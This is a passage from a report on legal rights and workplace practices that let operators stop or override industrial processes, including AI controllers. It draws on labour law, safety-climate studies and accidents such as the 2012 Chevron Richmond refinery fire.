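The directive takes effect through national law, which can give workers stronger rights. In France, a worker may leave if they have reasonable grounds to think the danger is serious and imminent, and the employer may neither punish them nor deduct pay. French workers must also report any defect they notice in protective systems, which would include a sensor that fails to detect people. They may not leave in a way that creates a new serious and imminent danger for someone else, so an operator who walked away from a reactor with the stirrer off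 could lose her protection.

### Refusing and stopping work in the United States

American workers' general right to refuse dangerous work is narrow. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids retaliation against workers who exercise their rights under it, and a federal regulation extends this protection to some refusals to work. The worker must refuse in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. The danger must be one that a reasonable person would see as a real risk of death or serious injury, and there must be too little time for an inspector to deal with it. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to correct the problem.

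The US Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1980, in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above a factory floor. A colleague had recently fallen through it to his death. Their employer sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. The Court noted that the regulation does not require employers to pay workers for the time they refuse to work. A worker who suffers retaliation has 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, and only the department can sue under this law.

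A technician could use this right to stay out of a robot cell with a faulty detector. It helps the reactor operator very little, because she isn't refusing to expose herself to danger when she switches a controller to manual. She may be in a protected control room while the people at risk are outside.

American training rules are more specific, but each covers only part of the job. Under the federal lockout standard, people who service machines must isolate them from their energy sources so they can't start unexpectedly. The employer must train these workers to recognise and control hazardous energy, teach the machine's ordinary users the purpose of the procedure, and tell everyone else nearby never to restart a locked-out machine. It must also retrain people when a change in machines or processes creates a new hazard, and certify the training. These rules suit a technician who enters a robot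 cell, but they generally don't apply to normal production, when an operator supervises AI.

The US federal standard on process safety management covers plants with large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals. A plant's written procedures must state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. Operators need refresher training at least every three years, and the employer must train them in any change that affects their work before the changed process starts. If the invented reactor were in the United States and held enough of a listed chemical, the standard would require the employer to train its operators and assign them authority over emergency shutdowns. A new AI controller would almost certainly count as a change, and a retrained model arguably would.

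Two American industries have legal stop-work rules. On offshore oil and gas facilities in federal waters, companies must give all personnel the responsibility and authority to stop work, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides the risk has gone. Companies must also train people in the procedure.

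California's rule for oil refineries, in force since October 2017, followed a major fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. The rule separates three powers that other laws tend to combine.

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend to the operator in charge of a unit that it be partly or completely shut down because of a process safety hazard.
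- The qualified operator in charge may carry out that shutdown.

The last of these comes closest to what an overseer of industrial AI needs. It gives the power to the person who knows the unit, who can use it even if the hazard isn't imminent or a threat to them. Everyone else can raise the alarm without knowing which valve to close. This avoids much of the danger the offshore rule would pose in a chemical process, where a sudden stop by someone who doesn't understand the unit could make matters worse.

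### South Korea's version

South Korea has ratified Convention 155, and its Occupational Safety and Health Act lets workers stop work and evacuate when there is imminent danger of an industrial accident. They must report this to a supervisor without delay. Employers may not dismiss them or treat them unfavourably if they had reasonable grounds to believe the danger existed. The Act also requires employers to stop work when an accident is imminent and to provide regular safety training.

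In 2023, South Korea's Supreme Court overturned a ruling against a union official whose employer had disciplined him for leading colleagues out of a factory near a chemical leak. The decision shows that the protection can hold up in court, but the leak happened in 2016, so a worker may have to wait years for it.

### Who may stop what

| Rule | Who may do what | Grounds | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
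| ILO Convention 155 | Any worker may leave | Reasonable belief in imminent, serious danger to their own life or health | No undue consequences, as national practice defines them |
| Directive 89/391: leaving | Any worker may leave | Serious, imminent and unavoidable danger | No disadvantage |
| Directive 89/391: acting | Any worker who cannot reach a superior may take appropriate steps | Serious and imminent danger to anyone | No disadvantage, unless careless or negligent |
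| US general rule | An employee may refuse a task | Good faith; real danger of death or serious injury; no time for an inspector | No retaliation, but no guarantee of pay |
| US offshore rule | All personnel may stop any work | Imminent risk to people or the environment | No reprisal |
| California refineries | Anyone may refuse a task or recommend a shutdown; the operator in charge may shut down | Possible death or serious harm for a refusal; a process safety hazard for a shutdown | State law against retaliation |
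| South Korea | A worker may stop work and evacuate | Imminent danger of an accident | No dismissal or unfavourable treatment if the belief was reasonable |

Article 26 of the AI Act is not in the table because it requires employers to give overseers authority but does not protect an overseer who uses that authority. An overseer whose manager punished her for overriding an AI system would have to rely on the law in the table, general employment law or her contract.

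Nearly all these rules require a danger that is imminent and that a reasonable person would recognise. They work best for visible hazards, such as a wire-mesh screen that has already given way. When a model drifts, the operator may see only a slightly high temperature and suspect a problem, and the best time to intervene is before anyone could call the danger imminent. If she caps the feed at 127 °C and the trend turns out to be harmless, most of the rules in the table do not protect her.

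An employer can close this gap without new legislation by adopting California's division of powers in its own procedures and stating what evidence is enough for each action. At the reactor, for instance, any operator could be allowed to cap the feed whenever the temperature has risen by 5 degrees without an explanation, and to shut down if it keeps rising after the cap. The operator could then point to a written threshold and a temperature record, and would not have to prove that an accident was about to happen.

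## What employers and managers must learn and provide

A written threshold authorizes the reactor operator to cap the feed, but she has that authority in practice only if she can use it without being penalized. If she has to account for every lost minute the next morning, she will probably wait for the alarm next time, and so will the four colleagues who hear about it.

Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, call such gaps between policy and practice "decoupling". Most companies have a formal policy of putting safety first, but many keep it from affecting daily production. Workers learn the real priority by watching what supervisors do when safety and speed conflict. Managers can measure that priority by asking workers what their supervisors do in those situations. For example, Zohar and Luria (2003),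 in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, asked whether supervisors under pressure want people to work faster instead of by the rules.

### What an intervention costs the operator

Suppose the operator suspects a fault, and such suspicions are right one time in five. If she caps the feed, the plant loses half an hour of output. If she is right and does nothing, the reactor trips and the plant loses 20 hours. Doing nothing therefore loses four hours on average, so her employer should want her to cap the feed.

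Now suppose she loses €50 of her output bonus whenever she caps the feed, and €200 if the reactor trips on her shift. Capping the feed costs her €50 for certain, while waiting costs her €40 on average, so she earns more by letting the process run.

The plant could correct this by counting time lost to a good-faith intervention as normal production when it calculates the bonus. A larger penalty for trips would also change her incentives, but it would punish her for trips she could not have prevented and give her a reason to hide near misses. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review of 80 studies on senior managers, found mixed evidence on financial incentives. Some pay schemes directed managers' attention to safety, while others may have encouraged them to under-report incidents.

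Even without a bonus, the operator's experience discourages her from intervening. Zohar and Luria point out that working safely has immediate drawbacks, whereas its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. When she intervenes to prevent a trip, she sees the lost resin but can seldom be sure that the reactor would have tripped.

Output targets put similar pressure on supervisors, whom companies hold directly accountable for speed and productivity. A supervisor who is behind on the monthly target may question a stop near the end of the month that he would have accepted earlier.

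Thin staffing makes it harder for an operator to intervene. If she runs three units alone, nobody watches the other two while she stabilises the first, so she may wait until she is certain she needs to step in. The plant can reduce this problem by naming someone on each shift to take over the other units when she asks.

Contractors and their staff may have more to lose from stopping a machine than the factory's own employees do. If a contractor's technician stops a robot cell, the factory can ask the contractor to send someone else, without having to dismiss anyone. The contractor may also owe the factory money for the delay. A fair contract would require the factory to pay for time lost to good-faith stops and prohibit it from replacing someone for making one.

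### Evidence on supervisors' influence

Zohar and Polachek tested whether supervisors could change these expectations in a heavy-manufacturing company with 26 work teams. They randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback, but exchanged one team after its supervisor, who was about to retire, refused to take part. Researchers telephoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how much the supervisor had seemed to care about safety, speed and teamwork when they last spoke. Each supervisor in the feedback group had two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, in which he saw his team's average answers and set his own goals.

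The table compares average scores before and after the programme.

| | Supervisors with feedback | Supervisors without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate, the priority workers think their supervisor gives to safety (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' reports of their own safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

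Safety climate improved by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to the control group, and self-reported safe behaviour by about 0.3. The audit is the most convincing result because two outside consultants scored the teams without knowing which supervisors had received feedback. The telephone ratings are less reliable, since the feedback group's initial average for teamwork messages was reported as 0.77, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

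In an earlier trial that Zohar and Luria summarise, the share of supervisors' conversations that concerned safety rose from 9% to 58%, and minor injuries fell in the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback but not in the 18 control groups. Zohar and Luria then gave feedback to 13 supervisors at an oil refinery and kept their superiors informed. In the refining section, the share of conversations about safety rose from about 35% to 50% by the end of the programme and to about 70% in the following months. None of these trials measured whether workers became more willing to stop a process or override an automated system.

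Feedback may work less well in a control room. *The effect of workers' visibility on effectiveness of intervention programs*, a study of five manufacturing companies, found that supervisors talked more often with workers they could easily see. Supervisors of remote or night-shift operators may need to call them at fixed times.

Other research is consistent with this but mostly reports correlations. *How is safety climate formed* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) combined 136 studies and found that safety climate was most strongly associated with how people at work treat one another, followed by the organisation's general climate and leadership. *The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers participated more in safety activities when leaders actively promoted safety, while passive leadership had no effect.

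Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes or raise doubts without embarrassment or punishment. The management scholar Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company in the 1990s and found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to seek feedback and discuss errors. Her study did not test whether managers could create it.

Training by itself is unlikely to make workers speak up. *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 90 reports, found that training improved safety knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations but safety participation, which includes voluntary acts such as raising concerns, by only 0.25. An average trained worker would therefore rank above about 81% of untrained workers in safety knowledge, but above only about 60% in safety participation.

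### What managers need to be taught

Managers make most of the decisions that determine whether an operator can intervene, often months before a fault occurs. Their training should therefore be based on those decisions.

**Buying a system.** Managers should learn to convert a supplier's accuracy figure into events per shift. If 99.5% of the reactor controller's settings are sound, it still produces an average of 2.4 harmful ones in an eight-hour shift. A manager who has done this sum will ask what happens next, and can put the answers in the contract while the plant still has bargaining power. The supplier should provide:

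- the limits of the training data and the list of known failures, which the operators' course depends on;
- logs of readings, outputs, model versions and interventions that the plant can open and keep without the supplier's help;
- a manual mode, and preferably a simpler automatic controller, that works when the AI or the network is down;
- notice of every update, the right to refuse it, and a way back to the previous version;
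- a copy of the controller for the plant's simulator.

Some suppliers will refuse to describe their training data because it is commercially sensitive. The plant could instead accept a statement of the conditions in which the supplier tested the model, and treat all other conditions as untested. Before making the final payment, managers should have their own operators take over from the system while an engineer introduces faults.

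**Assigning overseers.** In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma says that companies often point to an organisation chart when he asks who oversees their AI. He argues that they should be able to say who the person is, what they may decide, what should prompt them to intervene and whom they should call. Sharma sells compliance services and bases this on about a dozen companies, but a manager can easily check these four points on any shift.

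Managers must also learn to estimate workload. If an operator oversees three units, and each takes up 10% of her shift at unrelated times, she will already be busy with another unit at about one alarm in five. A plant that relies on an immediate response has to reduce that figure, whatever her average workload is.

**Approving model changes.** The person who approves an update should not receive a bonus for installing it by a certain date. For a few days, the new version can calculate settings without controlling the reactor, so that engineers can compare them with the old version's. The comparison will show large differences but not how the reactor would respond to the new settings, so the plant also needs to test the new version on past faults in a simulator. The manager should make sure that every shift has had its briefing and simulator run before the new version takes control.

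When an operator stops a unit, she will remember the first question her manager asks. Managers should start with "What did you see?", which produces useful information, rather than "When can we restart?", which shows her that restarting is what matters to them. They should practise this conversation with someone playing the operator, and learn to leave the unit stopped until someone has found the cause or taken responsibility for restarting without knowing it.

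**Reading override records.** A mistaken override is not necessarily a sign of poor work. The table compares two imaginary operators who each oversee 2,000 settings, 10 of them harmful. Each mistaken override loses 10 minutes of production, and each missed harmful setting loses 20 hours.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings overridden | 9 | 6 |
| Sound settings overridden | 40 | 0 |
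| Share of overrides that were mistaken | 82% | 0% |
| Production lost to mistaken overrides | 400 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Production lost to missed settings | 1,200 minutes | 4,800 minutes |
| **Total lost** | **1,600 minutes** | **4,800 minutes** |

A manager who read only the override log would praise B and retrain A, although B costs the plant three times as much. The manager also needs a sample of the settings that nobody overrode to see the difference. Setting a target for the number of overrides would make the log even less useful, because operators would change their behaviour to meet it. If A and several colleagues keep overriding sound settings in the same situation, the screen or the model probably needs attention.

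### Reviewing a mistaken but reasonable stop

The following incident is invented. At 23:30, maintenance staff take one of a reactor's two cooling pumps out of service and forget to tell the night shift. By 02:10, the temperature has risen from 120 °C to 125 °C. The operator doesn't know why, so she caps the feed, as the plant's rule allows. By 02:40, the temperature has reached 127 °C. She calls her supervisor twice, gets no answer and shuts the unit down in the correct order.

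The plant loses three hours of production. Engineers later run the event in the simulator and find that the reactor did not need to stop, because the temperature would have levelled off at 128 °C, below the alarm.

The reviewer should judge the decision by what the operator could have known at 02:40. Both temperature sensors agreed, the feed matched its target, and nothing on her screen showed that a pump was off. Under the rule, she had to shut down if the temperature kept rising after the cap. In the plant's records, one in four such rises had ended in a trip, so carrying on would have lost five hours on average (a quarter of the 20 lost in a trip), compared with three for the shutdown. The possibility of injury was a further reason to stop.

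Reviewers who know how an event ended tend to think the people involved should have known too. To guard against this, the reviewer shows the recording up to 02:40 to the other four operators without telling them the outcome. Three say they would have shut the unit down.

The review ends with these decisions.

1. The operator keeps her bonus, and her manager explains the cause to her and thanks her for acting.
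2. The maintenance manager changes the work permit so that nobody can take a pump out of service until the shift has signed for it.
3. Engineers add the pumps' status to the operator's screen.
4. The plant manager provides a second number to call at night.
5. The rule on shutting down stays as it is.

Coaching would be reasonable if the operator had signed for the pump at the start of her shift and forgotten about it. Disciplining her would make sense only if she had stopped the unit for a reason she knew to be false.

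### The moral crumple zone

If the reactor had overheated that night because the operator left it running, investigators would have found her name in the log and might have stopped there. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases in which people blame an accident on someone who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

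Her industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Filters in the water system had caused trouble for weeks, but managers chose not to shut the reactor down. Workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the flow of water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

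Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator and seldom to the people who designed the control room, postponed repairs or told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

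Elish developed the idea from a few well-known accidents, so her work can't show how often blame falls this way. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months examining them and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that a company should examine the logs and the design before naming a culprit.

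Fair accountability would require managers to answer for the decisions they control. For each risk assessment that lists "operator supervises" as a safeguard, a named manager should sign a statement that the operator has the information, time and staffing to supervise. Managers should also record which reported faults they decided not to fix, and why. Investigators could then start with those documents and what the operator could see, before considering what she did. This would not excuse an operator who ignored a clear warning.

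### Agreements with workers

In June 2020, Europe's main employers' organisations and trade unions signed a framework agreement on digitalisation. They agreed that people should remain in control of AI at work, and that companies should assess risks such as cognitive fatigue before using it (European Social Partners, 2020). Employers and workers' representatives are to examine a new technology together, agree on a strategy, try out measures and monitor the results. The representatives should receive the facilities and information they need, and the measures may include expert support.

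The agreement is useful as an agenda, but it mostly lists "measures to be considered". The signatories gave their national members three years to implement it in their own ways. It doesn't define human control or give anyone the power to stop a system. It mentions staffing levels and a no-blame culture only in its chapter on contacting workers outside working hours, although both matter at least as much in a control room.

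Germany gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's employees, a more definite right. Since 2021, its Works Constitution Act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the council doesn't have to prove it needs one, and the employer pays. Such an expert could read the supplier's test results for the reactor controller and explain what they leave out.

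In the United States, recent bargaining over automation has focused on jobs. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that restricts automation in ports. General Motors has installed about 50 collaborative robots, which work beside people without fences, at its Factory ZERO in Detroit, while more than 1,000 union members are laid off. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future*, the local union's president also worries about safety because one of the robots recently malfunctioned. But union leaders set out no detailed bargaining demands on automation at the United Auto Workers' convention in June 2026.

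A union that wanted to protect the ability to intervene could bargain for bonuses that don't count good-faith stops against workers, a relief operator on each shift, notice of model updates and a seat on reviews. These demands would cost an employer much less than a promise not to automate, so they might be easier to win.

### Employers' objections

Employers object to the cost of such arrangements. Feedback for supervisors is fairly cheap. Zohar and Polachek's programme needed at most about 20 hours of telephone calls and 20 hours of meetings for its 13 supervisors, plus the supervisors' own time and the analysis. Relief operators and spare controllers cost far more, and a small workshop may not be able to afford them. It could instead limit the AI to giving advice, or to tasks in which a mistake would only waste material.

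Consultation and testing also cause delays that may put a company behind its competitors. The Commonplace opinion piece *Breaking AI's Black Box* proposes that American companies with at least 500 employees consult their workers before introducing any AI that affects working conditions. It argues that no company would fall behind if all large employers did this together, but that would not help against foreign competitors, whom carmakers in particular fear. A better argument is that companies can do much of the consultation while engineers test the system, when they would have to wait anyway.

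Some employers fear that workers will stop machines to get a rest or to gain an advantage in a dispute. Written thresholds and recordings make this easier to detect. For example, they would show if an operator capped the feed just before every meal break while the temperature was steady at 120 °C. Frequent overrides alone are poor evidence of misuse, since the careful operator in the table made 40 mistaken ones. Some misuse would probably still escape notice. If one operator capped the feed without good reason every week, and each cap lost half an hour of production, the plant would lose 26 hours a year. It would still gain overall if the freedom to cap the feed prevented two trips.

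## Whether workers stop unsafe work in practice

Most research on stopping unsafe work is about why workers carry on when they should stop, although employers worry that workers will stop machines without good reason. The research covers hazardous work in general, such as repairing water mains and running refineries, and the main studies did not involve AI.

The studies are most useful on whether workers have the authority and willingness to stop work. A worker who stops may lose output, annoy a supervisor or look foolish, whatever caused the danger. The studies are less useful on whether workers notice a hazard, because the workers in them had usually recognised it already. A welder can smell gas, but the reactor operator has only a reading of 127 °C, which may not indicate a problem.

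Stopping an AI system should be easier than stopping a colleague in one respect, because workers often hesitate to interrupt colleagues for fear of offending them. But an industrial process can be harder to stop than a repair job. A repair crew can leave a leaking pipe until the next day, while the reaction in a reactor continues after its operator has decided to stop.

### What counts as a stop

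"Stopping work" can mean at least four different things, and they leave very different records.

| Action | Example | Usual record |
|---|---|---|
| Formal stop: a worker invokes the employer's stop-work rule | The operator shuts the reactor down and reports it under the rule | A form and an investigation |
| Legal refusal: a worker declines a task under the law | A technician will not enter a robot cell with a faulty detector | The employer's file, and sometimes an inspector's |
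| Informal pause: a worker interrupts a job briefly | An operator tells a colleague to step back from a valve | None |
| Changed method: the work continues in another way, at another time or with other people | The operator switches to the conventional controller for the rest of the batch | Perhaps a line in the shift log |

A formal stop can take time. SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, describes six steps: stop the work, notify the people affected, investigate, correct the hazard, resume and follow up. Under this procedure, workers complete a stop-work form only if the people involved agree that the concern was valid. A count of forms would therefore leave out every stop that turned out to be unnecessary, even if stopping was reasonable at the time.

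Government counts of legal refusals have a similar gap. In Ontario, for example, the employer investigates first, and a government inspector becomes involved only if the worker still refuses. The inspectors' figures therefore miss the most successful refusals, those the employer settled by fixing the hazard.

A count also has to separate calls for help from stops. At Toyota, an assembly-line worker who sees a problem pulls the andon cord to summon a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the worker's station. If they solved 95 of every 100 problems in time, 100 pulls would lead to only five stops. Many pulls are for badly fitted parts that pose no danger, so even a reliable count would be a poor measure of how often workers stop unsafe work.

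The cord's design is still relevant to AI because, like the temporary interventions that Herrmann describes, it gives workers an option between stopping the line and doing nothing. They can ask for help without being certain. A button that called a second operator to the reactor screen would serve the same purpose, as long as someone was free to come.

### Six crews at a water utility

The most detailed observations of workers stopping come from Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, a study from Griffith University in Australia. Havinga spent three months at a water utility. For this study he relied mostly on six crews, ten operators in all, who repaired burst mains, leaking pipes and broken hydrants. He rode with them in their trucks, watched them work and questioned them between jobs. His original subject was how the company's safety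 rules affected daily work. He became interested in stopping when he overheard two fairly new operators discussing it, as he explains in a podcast, The Safety of Work's *Ep.75 How are stop work decisions made?*

The study counts a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members. By this definition, stopping was routine. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, and handed over several after only looking at the site. More than half the days Havinga observed included at least one stopped job. Two-person crews with an excavator stopped less often, but still more than once a week on average.

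Operators' reasons for handing over a job were mostly practical. The job needed different tools or a bigger crew, would outlast the shift, or would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Operators also mentioned fatigue, noise at night and faults they couldn't diagnose, although Havinga did not see anyone stop for these reasons. They saw handing over as a way to get the job done well, not as a safety decision. It could still make the work safer, because the next crew might bring better equipment or more people.

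Written procedures rarely led anyone to stop. The crews had to complete checklists before certain hazardous tasks, and all but one crew said some items were impossible. Some ticked those items, others left them blank or put a cross beside them, but they all then did the work in much the same way. They also had to inspect their vehicles before every shift. One operator said a thorough inspection could take a two-person crew two hours, and crews expected complaints from supervisors if they spent that long. They saw little point in stopping over a requirement that the next crew couldn't meet either.

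Havinga saw only one stop that followed a checklist requirement. An operator found that a job lay inside a rail corridor, where the company required a railway observer, so he called the dispatchers and his supervisor to say he needed one. He had not opened the checklist, but he knew the rule. In this case stopping would change the conditions, because whoever did the job later would have an observer.

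Crews found it easy to stop because dispatchers expected some jobs to come back and did not ask for a justification. Operators also knew of colleagues who had not been punished for stopping because they were tired. Stopping was harder when a customer had no water, when the crew had already dug a hole, or when a job was urgent and no other crew was available. One crew with older equipment realised that its method might damage the pipes around a house. It considered handing the job over, but instead changed its plan to reduce the risk and carried on.

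These findings depend heavily on what counts as stopping work. The definition includes a crew that hands over a job because its shift is ending, which doesn't show that the crew would defy a supervisor over a dangerous trench. Havinga says on the podcast that difficult decisions to stop probably exist too, and that he wants to draw attention to the easy ones. The study covers a single company and does not compare accident rates, so it can't show that frequent stopping prevented injuries.

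The crews could stop easily because they had somewhere to send the job. The reactor operator has a similar option if the plant keeps a conventional controller that she can switch to without asking permission. If her only alternative to the AI is a shutdown that loses most of a day's production, the decision to stop is harder.

### Focus groups and interviews

Workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry described stopping as much harder. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with people in various roles and concluded in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* that stopping depends on circumstances as well as the individual's willingness. According to Havinga and colleagues, the obstacles these workers described included fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the risk, doubts about their own credibility and job insecurity. Support from managers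 and teammates made stopping easier, as did specific procedures and an explicit authority to stop, because workers could cite them as their reason.

A written rule is most useful when a worker has to argue for stopping, and the water crews seldom had to, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about procedures. Their methods also favour different kinds of stop. David Provan, who co-wrote the focus-group study, says on the podcast The Safety of Work that his team never observed decisions to stop as they happened. People discussing safety stops in a meeting are likely to remember the conflicts and forget routine handovers, such as passing on a job that needed a bigger excavator. A researcher riding in a crew's truck sees many handovers but could wait years to see a serious conflict.

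For the Lund University master's thesis *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people with experience of safety-critical industries in Western Canada. Greenshields found that formal schemes were well intended but became counterproductive, because a formal stop brought bureaucracy and a possible reprimand. In practice, workers prevented harm by casually telling colleagues when those colleagues were in a dangerous position. Even this carried a risk, since the company's reporting system might treat the situation as a near miss.

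Six interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the thesis's title overstates what they show. But the complaint about bureaucracy is plausible, given the six steps and the form that SHRM describes. Informal warnings also have no direct equivalent when the hazard is a controller, because workers can't talk to it as they would to a person. The closest substitute may be a temporary cap on the feed that requires only a two-line note.

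### What surveys can measure

Surveys reach many more people, but their results are easy to misread. In 2010, the consulting firm RAD Group surveyed 2,600 workers, mainly in oil and gas services, who said they intervened directly in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites the survey in its accident report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). *Stop-work authority*, an article in the magazine Safety+Health, seems to describe the same survey but gives a share of workers instead of a share of unsafe acts, reporting that more than 60% of workers would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe.

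These claims are different. If every worker intervened in 39% of cases, all would speak up sometimes, but the magazine's wording suggests that most workers never would. The accident report's version is more cautious, but it still relies on people's memory of what they saw and did, and leaves out unsafe acts they didn't notice.

The two accounts also emphasise different reasons for not intervening. In the accident report, workers worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, and doubted that they could stop the unsafe act. The magazine mentions fear of retribution and of being ostracised. A colleague's anger matters less when the hazard is an AI system, but the fear of punishment would remain. Nearly all the workers said their employer had a stop-work policy, so a policy alone was evidently not enough to reassure them.

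### The Chevron Richmond refinery fire

Chevron gave everyone at its refinery in Richmond, California, the authority to stop unsafe work. At about 15:50 on 6 August 2012, an operator found a puddle under an insulated pipe that was dripping about 40 times a minute. The pipe carried light gas oil at roughly 340 °C, close to the temperature at which the oil can catch fire in air without a spark. The operator saw that nobody could isolate the pipe while the unit was running.

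His supervisor and the shift team leader judged the leak serious, but not serious enough for a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department. Over the next two and a half hours, about 40 people gathered at the leak. Inspectors told them that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but that recent measurements showed it should last until planned maintenance in 2016. The group concluded that the cause was probably local, such as a support rubbing against the pipe, and considered fitting a clamp.

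They decided to remove the insulation to see the hole. Firefighters first pulled at it from the ground with a long hooked pole, but the pipe moved and the group judged the method too dangerous. Contractors then built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed up to cut off the metal covering. White vapour came out, and they continued. Some of the oil-soaked insulation caught fire, and colleagues put it out with hoses. The firefighters came down, and the hose teams knocked off more insulation with jets of water, and by then oil was spraying from the pipe.

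Managers only then decided to shut the unit down, a process that takes hours. A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 people and ignited at about 18:30. Eighteen escaped just before it ignited, and the other, a firefighter inside a fire engine, got out through the flames without physical injury. In the following weeks, more than 15,000 local people sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted about 20.

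Several workers had been uneasy, and some recommended a shutdown, but nobody formally used their authority to stop the work. One told investigators that he gave his opinion and walked away, leaving the decision to the head operator. Another asked whether they should stop and reconsider, and was told it was an emergency and the job had to be done at once. He said he gave up because "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

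An earlier shutdown might not have prevented the release, because it could have taken longer than the two hours and 40 minutes between the operator finding the leak and the fire starting. But it would have removed the main reason for stripping the insulation while people stood nearby. Stripping the insulation may have made the leak worse, since the tip of the hooked pole matched an apparent puncture in the pipe.

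The group also had misleading information. The refinery monitored the pipe's thickness at 19 points, none of them on the section that failed. That section contained very little silicon, which made it corrode faster than the sections around it. Even someone with the courage to stop work had reason to think the pipe was sound if they trusted the measurements, just as the reactor operator may trust a normal-looking screen.

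Workers at the Richmond refinery had successfully used their authority to stop work when someone skipped a step, worked in unsafe weather or lacked protective equipment. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they had difficulty using it for leaks, vibration and other process problems, especially when the remedy might be a shutdown. In April 2010, operators there objected to running a unit with a leaking jet-fuel pipe, but the unit ran for another two days, until the leak became much worse. An operator who doubts an AI controller is usually dealing with a process problem too.

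Chevron had some warning that workers were reluctant to stop unsafe work. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics, 95% said people should stop unsafe work by anyone at any time, but only 68% said they would. The share who thought stopping unsafe work could get them into trouble rose from 7% in 2008 to 12% in 2010.

The surveys also found that the share of managers and engineers willing to stop unsafe work by anyone at any time fell from 77% to 64%. The accident report calls this change statistically significant, but only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008. A standard test that allows for chance variation in both surveys gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the fall may be due to chance. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the rise in operators' and mechanics' fear of trouble, so that rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

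The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that refineries should not count stop-work authority as a safeguard against such accidents. Using that authority requires one person to contradict a group or a supervisor, often in an emergency, when contractors and equipment are already waiting. The agency wanted companies to set criteria in advance, so that people at a leak would only have to decide whether it met them. Chevron introduced a protocol of this kind after the fire. Workers may ignore criteria they consider impossible, as with the water utility's checklists, so a company should test the criteria with the people who will use them.

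### Why nobody in the group spoke up

The size of the group at Richmond may have made a stop less likely, because people tend to intervene less when others are present, which is known as the bystander effect. IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, applies this effect to stop-work rules and describes an experiment by the psychologists Darley and Latané. About 70% of participants helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, compared with about 40% when other people were there.

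There are two main explanations. Responsibility feels shared, so each person expects someone else to act. People who are unsure also take the calm of those around them as a sign that nothing is wrong. A worried worker at the leak would have seen dozens of colleagues, including inspectors and firefighters, who seemed to accept the plan, though some of them may have been just as worried.

However, participants in such experiments usually have no assigned role, whereas the refinery had an incident commander and several managers present. The worker who left the decision to the head operator may have been deferring to rank. Either way, it would help to name one person who must decide and to ask each specialist for their view before the work begins.

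A contractor's superintendent at a plant in West Texas had such a role. *Sounding off to stop the hurt* (Routh, 2016), a blog post for the US Department of Labor, describes how the superintendent and his crew were about to weld when they smelled gas from a leak about a metre away. The plant's staff covered the leak with a wet blanket and declared it safe, but he refused to let his six workers continue. He was responsible for the crew and could point to a visible, measurable hazard. Success stories are a natural choice for a government blog, so this one can't show how often superintendents refuse.

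Even with few colleagues around, a reactor operator on a night shift may assume that the supplier's engineers are watching the controller or that the automatic trip will deal with the problem. Her training should make clear which faults nobody else is monitoring.

### Whether training changes behaviour

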